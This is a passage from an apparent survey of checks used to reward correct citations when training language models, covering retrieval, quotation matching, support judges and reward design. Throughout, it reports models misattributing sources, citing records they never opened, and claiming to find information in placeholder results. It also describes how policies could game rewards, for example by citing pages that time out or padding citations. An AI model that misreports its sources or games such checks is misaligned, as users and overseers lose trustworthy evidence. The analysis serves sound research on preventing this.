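A search usually returns a list of titles and snippets before the model opens any document. If the log includes everything on that list, a model can pass the retrieval check by citing a document after reading one line of it. InternReviewer's log has a related weakness. Its summaries come from another language model, so the reviewer may never see a sentence of the paper it cites.

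*ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) shows how much the definition can matter. In this benchmark, AI agents trace money stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 through public ledgers, and must cite the ledger records that establish each movement of funds. The main score counts a movement only if the agent retrieved every record it cites for it. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, got credit for 10% of the movements, and would have got credit for 54% without the retrieval condition.

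Most of the unretrieved records had appeared in lists, but Claude Code had never opened them. Most of its claims about them match the ledger. Yu and colleagues suspect that it filled in the contents from its memory of the case, which it named in 21 of 31 transcripts. A retrieval check would penalize even the correct citations. That seems right in training, because relying on memory works only for famous cases, and neither the model nor the checker can use the log to detect when memory has failed.

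ABF-Bench also has its own version of the "undecided" verdict for lookups that fail. Its checker returns one of three verdicts on each operation (one or more movements that belong together):

- Valid: the cited records support every part of the claim.
- Invalid: the records contradict the claim, or the agent broke the rules on how to report it.
- Indeterminate: anything else, in particular when evidence is missing and nothing contradicts the claim.

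A failed retrieval leaves the claim indeterminate. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models, instead rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the source, and marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before deciding. This puts the burden of proof on the agent, which is reasonable in an audit but less so in training, where the search tool may be at fault.

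The third verdict, indeterminate, can be exploited if it becomes part of a reward. If a valid citation earns 1, an indeterminate one 0 and an invalid one −1, a policy that can't find support for a sentence scores higher by citing a page that always times out than by citing one the checker can read. ABF-Bench gives no credit for indeterminate claims, and these claims lower the share of submitted operations that pass.

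It is better to use the log, which shows whether the search tool or the model was at fault. A citation should be left undecided only if the search tool returned an error, and it should fail if the model cited something it never requested. *ATTRICITE* keeps a search error in the record, gives that step no reward, and lets the model search again if it has any of its five actions left.

### Finding the quotation

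The basic quotation check searches the stored text of the cited document for the string between the quotation marks. It should search only that document, since a search of the whole log would accept a real quotation attributed to the wrong source.

An exact comparison fails on trivial differences, so programs first normalize both the quotation and the source text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a cautious version of this check. Its code converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, replaces each run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, and then requires the whole quotation to appear unbroken in the source. The quotation must also have at least two words and eight characters, which rules out "the" but still allows a short phrase such as "the trams".

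Every further tolerance lets in some honest quotations and some false ones, as these invented examples show.

| Source | Quotation | Rule that accepts it | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the “burden” of the trams | the "burden" of the trams | convert curly quotation marks | yes |
| a burden on the rate- (line break) payer | a burden on the ratepayer | rejoin words split at a line end | yes |
| repairs of £1.5 million | repairs of £15 million | delete punctuation | no |
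| The council agreed to hear the staff before any decision to close the trams | The council agreed … to close the trams | match the parts around an ellipsis separately | no |
| a bnrden on the ratepayer (scanning error) | a burden on the ratepayer | allow a few wrong characters | yes |
| The council did not vote to close the trams | The council did vote to close the trams | allow a few wrong characters | no |

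*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which trained a model to recognize emotions, uses the last rule as a training reward. It converts quotations to lower case, deletes punctuation and looks for an exact match. In ambiguous cases it accepts a Levenshtein similarity of at least 0.85. Dropping "not" from the sentence about the council's vote takes four edits in 43 characters, a similarity of 0.91, so the reversed sentence would pass that threshold.

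Ellipses are harder to rule out, because honest writers use them. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and left out the text between. Lawyers quote statutes this way, but a simple string search would flag the result as fabricated. GRACE therefore sorts quotations into six grades, from an exact match down to no match. One grade, which GRACE accepts, covers quotations in separate pieces that all occur word for word. GRACE drops questions whose quotations are only partly in the act.

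Even an exact comparison can give the wrong result on a table. Suppose the transport survey prints the years 1945 and 1952 in one row and the passenger figures, 4.1 and 2.0 million, in the row below. A program that extracts the text row by row gets "1945 1952 4.1 2.0". The checker would then accept the quotation "1952 4.1", which pairs the year with the wrong figure, and reject the correct "1952 2.0".

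The tolerances matter more for some models than for others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines. Their program accepts exact matches, matches after normalizing case, symbols and formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. The table shows the share of quotations accepted under each rule for five of the models.

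| Model | Exact | After normalization | With ellipsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 66.2% |
| glm-4.7-flash | 61.7% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 78.8% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 94.5% |
| claude-opus-5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

For the strongest models, a developer could use the exact rule and lose almost none of the quotations that the looser rules accept, but for claude-haiku-4.5 it would reject more than a third of them. Citation training often starts from small models, so the choice of rule is likely to matter.

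Sometimes a quotation fails the check because of how the source text is stored. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) ran a string search on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, and 90.1% passed. Many of the failures were caused by the database rather than the model. Some quotations came from text that the database kept in another column. Others contained quotation marks, which the database stores with a backslash in front, so the strings didn't match. As a training reward, this check would have taught the model to avoid passages that contain quotation marks.

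Web pages also change. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) records which version of the documents a run used, along with a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. If the hash or the quotation doesn't match, the citation fails before the program checks whether the source supports the claim. For training, the simplest policy is to keep the text the model saw and never fetch the page again.

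An exact match makes a passage traceable, as *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out, but it doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' test, claude-opus-5 gave an exact or near-exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, as judged by a language model that agreed closely with two human annotators. Most of the others were partly supported. For example, one answer advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the sections that claude-opus-5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

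### VERA-8B

In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) built these checks into a complete training system. Their model searches reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for nine kinds of audit risk, such as weak internal controls or doubts about whether the company can stay in business. For each risk it finds, it gives a category, the identifier of a passage, an exact phrase from that passage and a short rationale. If it finds none, it abstains.

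The checker multiplies five tests, each worth 0 or 1:

$$V = I^{\text{parse}} \, I^{\text{tax}} \, I^{\text{id}} \, I^{\text{quote}} \, I^{\text{state}}$$

- Parse: the output is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.
- Category: every risk belongs to one of the nine kinds.
- Identifier: every cited passage is in the input.
- Quotation: the phrase occurs in the text after normalization.
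- Consistent abstention: a model that abstains lists no risks.

One failure makes the product zero. Even a perfect score leaves a gap, though, because company reports are full of alarming phrases that mean little. Liu and Chen therefore add a rulebook based on public auditing standards. For a passage $e$ and a risk category $k$, it computes

$$G_k(e) = q(e)\, s_k(e)\, v_k(e)\, (1 - z(e))$$

where $q$ requires an exact quotation, $s_k$ a suitable section and context, and $v_k$ a passage that supports this particular risk. The last factor excludes anything that is purely historical or already fixed ($z = 1$).

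The following three invented sentences would all pass a quotation check, but only the first should pass all four tests. The first is "Our internal controls were not effective at year end". The second, "In 2019 we found a material weakness, which we have since corrected", fails because $z$ is 1. The third, "Any failure of our controls could harm our business", should fail on $v_k$ because it is boilerplate that nearly every company prints. The hard part is $v_k$, which Liu and Chen describe only in general terms, so it's difficult to judge how well fixed rules can determine it.

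They used the rulebook to build training examples from 1,352 filings, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce them, and then trained it further with GRPO. They tested the model on 310 filings from companies that were not in the training data.

| | Base model | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 for detecting any risk | 13.0% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
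| Claims without admissible evidence | 65.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Recall of verified positives | 27.7% | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 94 positive filings, so the rise in recall from 91.5% to 93.6% amounts to two filings. The confidence intervals for the change include zero, and a McNemar test, which uses only the cases where one model is right and the other wrong, gives p = 1.0. Comparing against the base model also overstates the gain from fine-tuning, because nine in ten of the base model's outputs were not valid JSON. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model with no training on the task, always produced valid JSON and left 16.0% of its claims without admissible evidence.

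GRPO's small contribution would be expected from the way it computes advantages. If each answer has a 97% chance of passing a check, more than three quarters of groups of eight contain no failure, and the check provides no signal in those groups. VERA-8B's evidence rules probably had most of their effect earlier, when they were used to select the examples the model would learn from. InternReviewer, by contrast, started with a model that had no prior fine-tuning and nearly always failed the check.

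The reward was also far from purely rule-based, because two of its six terms compare the model's decision and list of categories with target answers and so need labels. The rulebook helped produce those labels, and the same checker scored the test. A mistake in the rulebook would therefore appear in the training data, the reward and the test, and the model would get credit for reproducing it. Liu and Chen report no assessment by human auditors that could reveal such a mistake.

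### Better quotations without a quotation check

The obvious comparison is with a model that learns the task without any evidence check. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) come close to providing one in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*. They used ContractNLI, in which human annotators compared contracts with 17 fixed statements. For each contract and statement, the annotators recorded whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and marked the passages that show this. The researchers hid these markings until the final test.

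They fine-tuned a model with nine billion parameters in two ways, neither of which used reinforcement learning. The simpler method trained it on verdicts without quotations. The other generated many answers with quotations, discarded those with the wrong verdict, and chose among the rest using a program that scores how closely each quotation matches the contract.

| | Untrained | Bare verdicts | Answers selected by quotation |
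|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 74.7% | 89.6% | 79.7% |
| Cases where every quotation is exact | 59.7% | 72.9% | 70.1% |
| Span F1 | 0.493 | 0.564 | 0.556 |

Span F1 measures how well the model's quotations agree with the passages that people marked, so it is a more independent test than anything in VERA-8B. It isn't entirely independent, because the scoring uses the same string matching as the selection program. Both methods improved span F1, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error, so a model that had never seen a quotation in training quoted about as well as one trained on carefully selected quotations.

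Nayakanti and colleagues attribute the first result to better verdicts. A model that wrongly decides that a contract doesn't mention something cites nothing, so better verdicts should lead to more citations. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. On cases with marked passages, the share of answers with a citation fell slightly, from 96.5% to 93.4%, while the citations became more exact. Learning the task seems to have also improved the quoting in some other way.

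The evidence check improved the citations but not the verdicts. On the same cases, the model trained on the selected quotations got nine fewer verdicts right than the untrained model but found 143 more of the marked passages. The size of that benefit is uncertain because each method had only one training run, on one set of contracts. Training on correct verdicts requires thousands of them, which a developer may not have, while a quotation check needs only the source text.

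The check also separated the candidate answers in only 21.8% of cases. In 70.6% they tied, usually because every quotation was already exact, and a fixed order of preference determined which answer was kept. Some of the tied quotations were surely better evidence than others, but a string comparison doesn't measure the quality of evidence.

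## Checking that the source supports the claim

A real source, properly retrieved and exactly quoted, can still fail to back the sentence that cites it. To catch this, a checker has to compare meanings, while rules can only compare text. How much the rules miss depends on the claim. Suppose the Saltmere council's accounts contain this sentence:

> Repairs to the trams cost the council £90,000 in 1952.

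Suppose a source says that repairs to the trams cost the council £90,000 in 1952, and two answers cite it. One contradicts the source by saying "Repairs to the trams did not cost the council £90,000 in 1952." The other rewords it as "In 1952 the council spent ninety thousand pounds mending its tramcars." A good checker rejects the contradiction and accepts the paraphrase. The table shows how six kinds of check, from the crudest to the most capable, would probably treat the two answers.

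| Check | What it computes | Rule-based | Contradiction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer string | whether the key phrase, "£90,000", occurs in the source | yes | accepts | rejects |
| Word overlap | share of the claim's distinct words that the source contains | yes | accepts (82%) | rejects (36%) |
| Numbers and fields | whether the claim's figures match the source's | yes | accepts | accepts |
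| Embedding similarity | how close the two texts lie in a trained model's map of meanings | no | probably accepts | accepts |
| Entailment model | estimated probability that the claim follows from the source | no | rejects | accepts |
| Language-model judge | a verdict from a general-purpose model that reads both texts | no | rejects | usually accepts |

The overlap verdicts assume a threshold of 60%, and the number check assumes a program that can read "ninety thousand".

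All three rule-based checks accept the contradiction. Rejecting any claim that contains "not" when the source doesn't would catch it, but would also reject "the council did not keep the trams" when the source reads "the council scrapped the trams". And it would accept "repairs cost £90,000" when the source reads "the council denied that repairs cost £90,000". Programmers can add rules for "denied", "failed to" and "hardly", but each new rule will have its own exceptions.

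### Strings, words and numbers

Searching for the answer string works best when the answer is a name or a date. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this check to train models that search Wikipedia and answer factual questions in a few words. Each search gives the model two blocks of text: the retrieved passages, and a list of facts the model recalls when it sees only the search query. Before answering, the model declares which block it is relying on. If the answer occurs in that block, the program adds 0.1 to the reward. A correct answer, judged against a gold answer, earns 1, and the right format earns 0.2.

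In one of their examples, Search-R1, a model trained without the check, looked up where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. The passages gave the date of signing and described the ratification, but none mentioned the place. The model wrote that, according to the search results, the treaty was signed in Paris. That is true, but a string search would expose the false attribution because "Paris" occurs nowhere in the passages. A typical false positive would be accepting the answer because a passage mentioned Paris for some other reason, and a typical false negative would be rejecting "the French capital" when the passages say "Paris".

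Huang and colleagues then replaced the string search with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and repeated the training. The average share of final answers that matched the gold answer, across seven question sets, was 0.4160 with the string search and 0.4187 with the judge. This score doesn't measure how well either check detects support. The choice of check also had little room to affect accuracy, since removing the check altogether lowered it only from 0.333 to 0.319 on the four sets of multi-step questions.

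The check had a larger effect on fabricated evidence. With it, 4.05% of answers relied on facts that were not in the model's information, compared with 6.75% without it. The paper does not report this rate for the version trained with the judge, which would have been the more useful comparison for citations.

String matching suits the task because a model usually copies a name as the passage spells it, and a bare name contains no negation for the match to miss. The method fails on yes-or-no answers because the word "yes" rarely appears in the evidence. With longer claims, it can find a match even when the source contradicts the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A search for "finite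 sum" that ignores word boundaries would succeed, because the string occurs inside "infinite sum".

Word overlap extends string matching to whole sentences, but it ignores word order, so "trams cost more than buses" and "buses cost more than trams" overlap completely. Its false negatives are typically accurate paraphrases, which makes it an awkward reward for a model that is supposed to write in its own words.

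Numbers are easier to check, because a program can convert "£90,000" and "ninety thousand pounds" to the same value. It gives a false positive when a claim attaches the right number to the wrong thing, such as saying that the buses cost £90,000 when the source gives that figure for something else. It gives a false negative when the model has rounded or calculated a figure from those in the source. For example, the transport survey supports the claim that ridership halved if it gives 4.1 million passengers in 1945 and 2.0 million in 1952, but the program finds no "half" to match. It needs a rule that divides one number by the other and allows some tolerance.

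Rules work best when the claim consists entirely of fields that a database also holds, as with bibliographic references. Kim and colleagues' rule-based tool reached no verdict on 14% of references. Among the rest, it caught 99.2% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 5.6% of the good ones.

Even here, accuracy depends a lot on the program. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study, a structured checker agreed with hand labels on only 23 of 50 citations. Adding a language-model judge raised that to 48. Only six of the 50 citations were fabricated, so at least 21 of the structured checker's 27 mistakes concerned real references. A program that called every citation real would have agreed with the labels on 44, only four fewer than the checker and judge together.

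Fields in a record can capture only part of most claims. For example, a record can hold the year the trams closed and the cost of repairs, but comparing fields can't confirm that the council closed the trams *because* of the cost.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To check a citation, a program would embed the claim and the passage and compare the two lists. This handles paraphrases well, but a sentence and its negation also tend to get similar lists, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. The comparison can also score a short claim too low when its support is one sentence in a long passage, because the rest of the passage affects the list too.

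The best-known figures in favor of embedding rewards for citation training come from a slightly different use. *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot et al., 2025) used embeddings to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, not with the cited law, so the embedding reward needs reference answers as labels. Separate rules scored the citations. A rollout that cited a section of law outside the supplied documents earned nothing, and other rollouts earned more the better their list of sections matched the correct list.

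They trained three seven-billion-parameter models with GRPO, once with the embedding reward and once with a judge that scored how fully the answer covered the reference answer and whether it contradicted the reference. The embedding reward was up to 2.5 times cheaper. In the table, consistency measures how well the models' test answers avoid contradicting the reference answers.

| Model | Citation F1: before / embedding / judge | Consistency: before / embedding / judge |
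|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.410 / 0.715 / 0.680 | 0.840 / 0.823 / 0.860 |
| Typhoon2 | 0.360 / 0.683 / 0.651 | 0.855 / 0.876 / 0.903 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.430 / 0.702 / 0.720 | 0.823 / 0.855 / 0.871 |

Typhoon2's citation F1 rose by 90% with the embedding reward and by 81% with the judge. Most of this improvement probably came from the citation rules. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 without any reward for the answer text, its citation F1 still rose by 56%, nearly nine tenths of that model's gain with the embedding reward.

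The consistency scores are more informative about embeddings. Training with the judge gave better scores on all three models, and Qwen2.5 trained with the embedding reward contradicted the reference answers slightly more than before training. A reward that mostly fails to detect negation would produce this pattern. But the judge's reward also included a contradiction score much like the one in the test, which gave it an advantage. On tax rulings, which none of the models had trained on, neither reward was reliably better, and Qwen2.5 cited worse after training with either.

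### Entailment models and judges

An entailment model processes the passage and the claim together, so it can detect that "did not cost" contradicts "cost" and that "mending" means much the same as "repairs". Its typical false positive is a claim that goes slightly further than the passage, such as "repairs ruined the council". It tends to reject good claims when the support is spread over several passages or requires a calculation.

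A language-model judge makes the same check using a general-purpose model and written instructions. It handles long sources better and can explain its verdict, but it takes more compute.

In July 2026, Leung and colleagues published a comparison of eight judges on one long report covering 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of the report's claims in 19 ways, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect or inserting a negation. Six language models proposed labels for the 624 claim-citation pairs, and a human reviewer checked every label. The cited page supported the claim in only about 115 pairs (18.4%).

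The judges caught nearly all the negations and about 86% of the subtlest changes, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person. In judging whether a source supports a claim, the eight judges had F1 scores within the margin of error of each other, even though the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. But judges with similar F1 scores made quite different mistakes. The last column in this table follows from the published F1 scores and rejection rates.

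| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected (of 115) | Bad citations accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 | 12 |

If a policy's citations were like those in the benchmark, 43% of the citations that GPT-5.4-mini rewarded would be bad. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share would be only 16%, but nearly half of the good citations would get no reward, and the policy might learn to cite less. Leung and colleagues conclude that judges' main problem is excessive strictness. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini was too lenient more than three times as often as it was too strict.

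The exact rates may not carry over to other material, because the benchmark is a single document full of deliberate errors. Still, a developer who picks a judge by F1 alone doesn't know which kind of mistake the policy will learn from.

### The argument against neural checkers

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, object to neural checkers for two reasons. First, neural checkers require a lot of computation. A short run of 100 steps, with 24 questions per step, 16 answers per question and about three sentences per answer, requires some 115,000 verdicts. Second, using them is circular, because a neural checker has learned from much the same text as the policy. Language models are worst at recalling facts about rare people and places, so the checker will be least reliable where the policy most needs correction.

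Their alternative, CorVer, counts words in Wikipedia:

1. A small trained model extracts a subject, a relation and an object from each sentence.
2. The program discards the relation and keeps the main words of the subject and object.
3. It counts the places in Wikipedia where all these words occur within 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other.
4. The sentence earns −0.3 if there are none, −0.1 for one to four, zero for five to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more.

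The count tracks correctness. Among 700 sentences that annotators checked, 23% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with 20 or more. Training with the count as a reward, alongside rewards for a correct answer and the right format, improved six models on all five question sets. The clearest evidence is a test that removed only the count. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 71.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, slightly below its 71.9% before training. With the count, it reached 76.5%.

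CorVer also beat four methods with neural checkers in 18 of 20 comparisons, and those methods took 4.8 to 8.4 times as long to train. But Fan and colleagues didn't have the budget to run them at full size, so they trained smaller adapters (the added weights that training adjusts) and in some cases sampled fewer answers. The comparison shows how the methods perform on a limited budget, but it doesn't show that counting words gives a more accurate signal than a neural checker does.

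The circularity argument is weaker for citations than for facts in general. A checker that judges truth from memory shares the policy's blind spots, but one that compares a claim with a passage depends more on understanding the words than on prior knowledge of the subject, because the passage supplies the relevant fact. Memory could still interfere if the checker accepts a true claim from memory when the passage doesn't address it.

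CorVer is also less effective for rare subjects. One model gained 3.7 points on questions about the least-viewed quarter of subjects and 9.0 on questions about the most-viewed quarter. A true sentence about a town as obscure as Saltmere would probably get a reward of −0.3. Because the program discards the relation, it also can't distinguish a company's buyer from its seller. When Fan and colleagues put the relation back into the search, the program rejected true sentences that were worded differently from Wikipedia, such as those using "directed" instead of "was the director of". Accuracy fell slightly and training took 1.7 times as long.

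CorVer estimates whether a claim is plausible without opening the cited source, so it could supplement but not replace a check that the source supports the claim. It also isn't fully rule-based, because a trained model does the extraction.

### Did the answer depend on the source?

A support check only compares a claim with its source, so it can't detect when a model wrote the claim from memory and then attached a source that happens to support it. A claim can also fail the check even though the model used the source, as when a model misreads "twelve buses" in a news article and writes "twenty".

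SelfCite tests for dependence by deleting text. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related test in reinforcement learning that replaces text instead. After every search, the model must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the useful ones. A rule gives +1 if the statement has the right format, the identifiers exist, and the model cites something if and only if it said the results were helpful. Otherwise it gives −1.

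A model can pass this rule by answering "yes" and citing anything on the list. The program therefore picks one step at random from those that passed, replaces the cited text with snippets on another topic, and measures the probability of "yes" again. If $q$ is the probability before the swap and $q'$ the probability after it, the reward is

$$R = q - q'$$

A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7, and one whose probability falls only to 0.88 earns 0.02. When the model has answered "no", the program instead plants a snippet that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability of "yes".

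Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem by replacing a search's results with the word "content". DeepResearcher, a model whose training rewarded only format and correct answers, wrote that it had found the information. Their model marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They describe the contrast as typical but give no rates. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a judge accepted 78.0% of their model's answers and 67.4% of those from a version of DeepResearcher with the same tools. The swap test was one of several differences between the two models, but running it twice per rollout made training more stable and raised the final score.

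The test measures only the "helpful" verdict at one step, not the final answer. Since the replacement snippets are off-topic, a model could earn the full reward by checking whether a passage is about the right subject, then answer from memory. A separate reward from a language-model judge compares the answer with the cited evidence, but that is another support check. The planted snippets need not be true, so the test may also teach the model to trust whatever looks relevant.

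In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) test whether an answer depends on the retrieved passages. They delete the passages from the model's context, keep the question, the search queries and the reasoning, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, they count it as dependent on the evidence. In one pool of 3,663 correct answers to questions from Google users, 1,648 (45%) did not change. In another check on the same question set, 28% did not change.

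If an answer stays the same after the cited passage is deleted, the model may still have used the passage, since it can both know a fact and read it. The survival rates therefore show only that the passage was often unnecessary. A more worrying possibility is that the model had already copied the fact into its reasoning, which the test leaves in place. Cheng and colleagues checked this by deleting the reasoning as well, and the verdict stayed the same in about 95% of cases. A changed answer is not conclusive either, because the deletion itself may have confused the model.

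Search-G1's reward gives credit for dependence on the evidence only when the answer is correct, and gives less when the model could probably have answered without searching, to avoid pushing it to look up what it already knows. Human annotators judged 180 correct answers from each of several trained models. The evidence failed to support 17.2% of the answers from Search-R1, 8.3% from a model trained with GPT-5 as a judge of support, and 5.0% from Search-G1. Rewarding dependence seems to improve support too, although Search-G1 and the model trained with the GPT-5 judge were nearly equal on 600 questions that every model answered.

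No quick rule can replace the deletion test. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict its result from the word overlap between answer and evidence, and got an AUC of 0.589, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Running the test on every rollout would require up to 16,000 extra answers for every 25 updates, as many as training already generates. The researchers instead trained small classifiers to predict the result from the policy's internal activations, which raised the AUC to 0.959.

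These classifiers must be retrained as the policy changes, because its activations change and so do the questions it can answer without help. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a classifier left unchanged for 150 updates fell to an AUC of 0.589, while one retrained throughout stayed at 0.878. The deletion procedure can remain fixed throughout training, but it requires generating extra answers.

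## Combining the checks into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so a designer with several checks has to decide how to combine them. Different ways of combining the same checks can give the highest reward to quite different answers.

Suppose a model answers the question about Saltmere's trams three times and gives the correct reason each time. The careful answer is short and has two sound citations. The long answer has ten citations, nine sound and one to an invented book. The third answer has no citations.

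### Count or share

If the program awards 0.1 for every sound citation, the long answer earns 0.9 and the careful one 0.2, which favors padding. If it instead scores the share of citations that are sound, the careful answer earns 1 and the long one 0.9, which favors shorter answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into the second problem when they trained models to write factual long answers. Rewarding only the share of supported claims taught the model to write less, because it is much easier to get one fact right than fifty. Their solution adds a damped count:

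$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. Because of the logarithm, the first supported claim adds $0.69\lambda$ to the middle term and the tenth only $0.10\lambda$. The last term is meant to discourage answers that are true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then recited many correct facts about immigration law. With all three terms, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average over six benchmarks, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. The reward needs no reference answers, but it depends on language models to extract the claims, check them and compare the answers.

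*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trained models to write research reports, limits the count using rules alone. One part of its reward multiplies the share of cited identifiers that lead to retrieved text by the share of cited claims that are not trivially short. It then multiplies the result by

$$0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\min\left(\frac{n}{6},\, 1\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of distinct valid citations and $d$ measures how well they are spread over the report. A report with one valid citation and nothing wrong gets at least 0.73, and one with six gets at least 0.9. Beyond six, the count adds nothing. Su and colleagues instead penalize excess in InternReviewer, by subtracting reward when a review has more than 3.5 citations per source.

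### The price of a bad citation

Suppose a sound citation earns 1 and a bad one costs $\lambda$. A citation that has probability $q$ of being sound then raises the expected score only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should cite whenever its chance of being right is above one half. A penalty of 2 raises that threshold to two thirds, and a penalty of 9 raises it to nine tenths. If the program averages the scores instead of adding them, a new citation raises the reward only if it scores above the answer's current average. When all the existing citations are sound, adding another can lower the reward but not raise it.

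A zero-tolerance reward gives an answer no credit if any of its citations is bad. If each citation independently has a 95% chance of being sound, an answer with two citations passes about 90% of the time, and an answer with ten passes about 60% of the time.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a zero-tolerance reward for factual accuracy in general rather than for citations. A language model compares the whole answer with up to eight retrieved passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They compared this with a reward for the share of supported claims, using an 8-billion-parameter model.

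| | Before training | Share of claims | Zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval score (a judge's preference) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Zero tolerance made the model write less. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The all-or-nothing rule doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the two rewards also check answers differently. When the researchers converted the share to a pass or fail with a 50% cutoff, answer quality still suffered. The check is more lenient than a citation check would be, because it passes claims that the passages never mention.

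### What to do with an answer that cites nothing

If an answer has no citations, the share of sound citations is zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose a score. Goyal chose −1, which was higher than the score that weak model got by citing. Many designers set this score by accident, as the three Saltmere answers show.

Three simple rewards combine the checks differently. The additive reward gives 1 for the correct reason, adds 0.1 for each sound citation and subtracts 0.3 for each bad one. The gated reward is the same, except that the point for the correct reason requires at least one citation and no bad ones. The zero-tolerance reward gives 1 if there are no bad citations and 0 otherwise.

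| Answer | Additive | Gated | Zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: two sound citations | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Long: nine sound, one invented | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No citations | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Each reward gives a different ranking. The additive reward ranks the long answer first and scores the careful answer slightly below the group's average of 1.27, so GRPO would make the careful answer less likely. The penalty for the invented book would have to exceed 0.7 for the careful answer to outscore the long one. The gated reward ranks the careful answer first. Zero tolerance gives it the same score as the answer that cites nothing, because an answer without citations can't contain a bad one. A zero-tolerance reward for citations therefore needs an extra rule requiring a citation in every factual sentence, or at least in every answer.

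### Small terms in a large sum

Designers of research agents often combine the checks in a weighted sum. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses weights of 0.70 for the quality of the report as scored against a rubric, 0.15 for citations, and 0.05 each for format, number of searches and length. Within the citation term, 40% comes from a lookup that checks whether the identifiers lead to evidence the model gathered, and 60% from a language model's judgment of whether that evidence supports the claims. The lookup therefore controls only 6% of the total reward. A model could lose the entire citation term and make up for it by gaining 0.86 points on the rubric's 0-to-4 scale.

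A term this small may do very little. *DR Tulu* continued training one partly trained model twice, once with the citation reward and once without. Average scores on four benchmarks were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without. This compares only one run of each kind on overall scores, so it can't rule out an effect on the citations themselves, but it gives no reason to think the extra term made the reports better.

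A gate prevents this sort of trade by making one part of the reward a condition for another. The reward can give credit for good citations only if the answer is right, or for a right answer only if the citations are good.

### Credit for citations only if the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained web-browsing agents on questions that require a chain of facts. An ordinary reward for the correct final answer lets an agent check the last link and ignore the rest. Their addition, CaRR, scores the chain. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names. During training, the program scores an answer in three steps:

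1. A judge, also a language model, checks which of the hidden names the answer gives. Only facts with all their names filled in go further.
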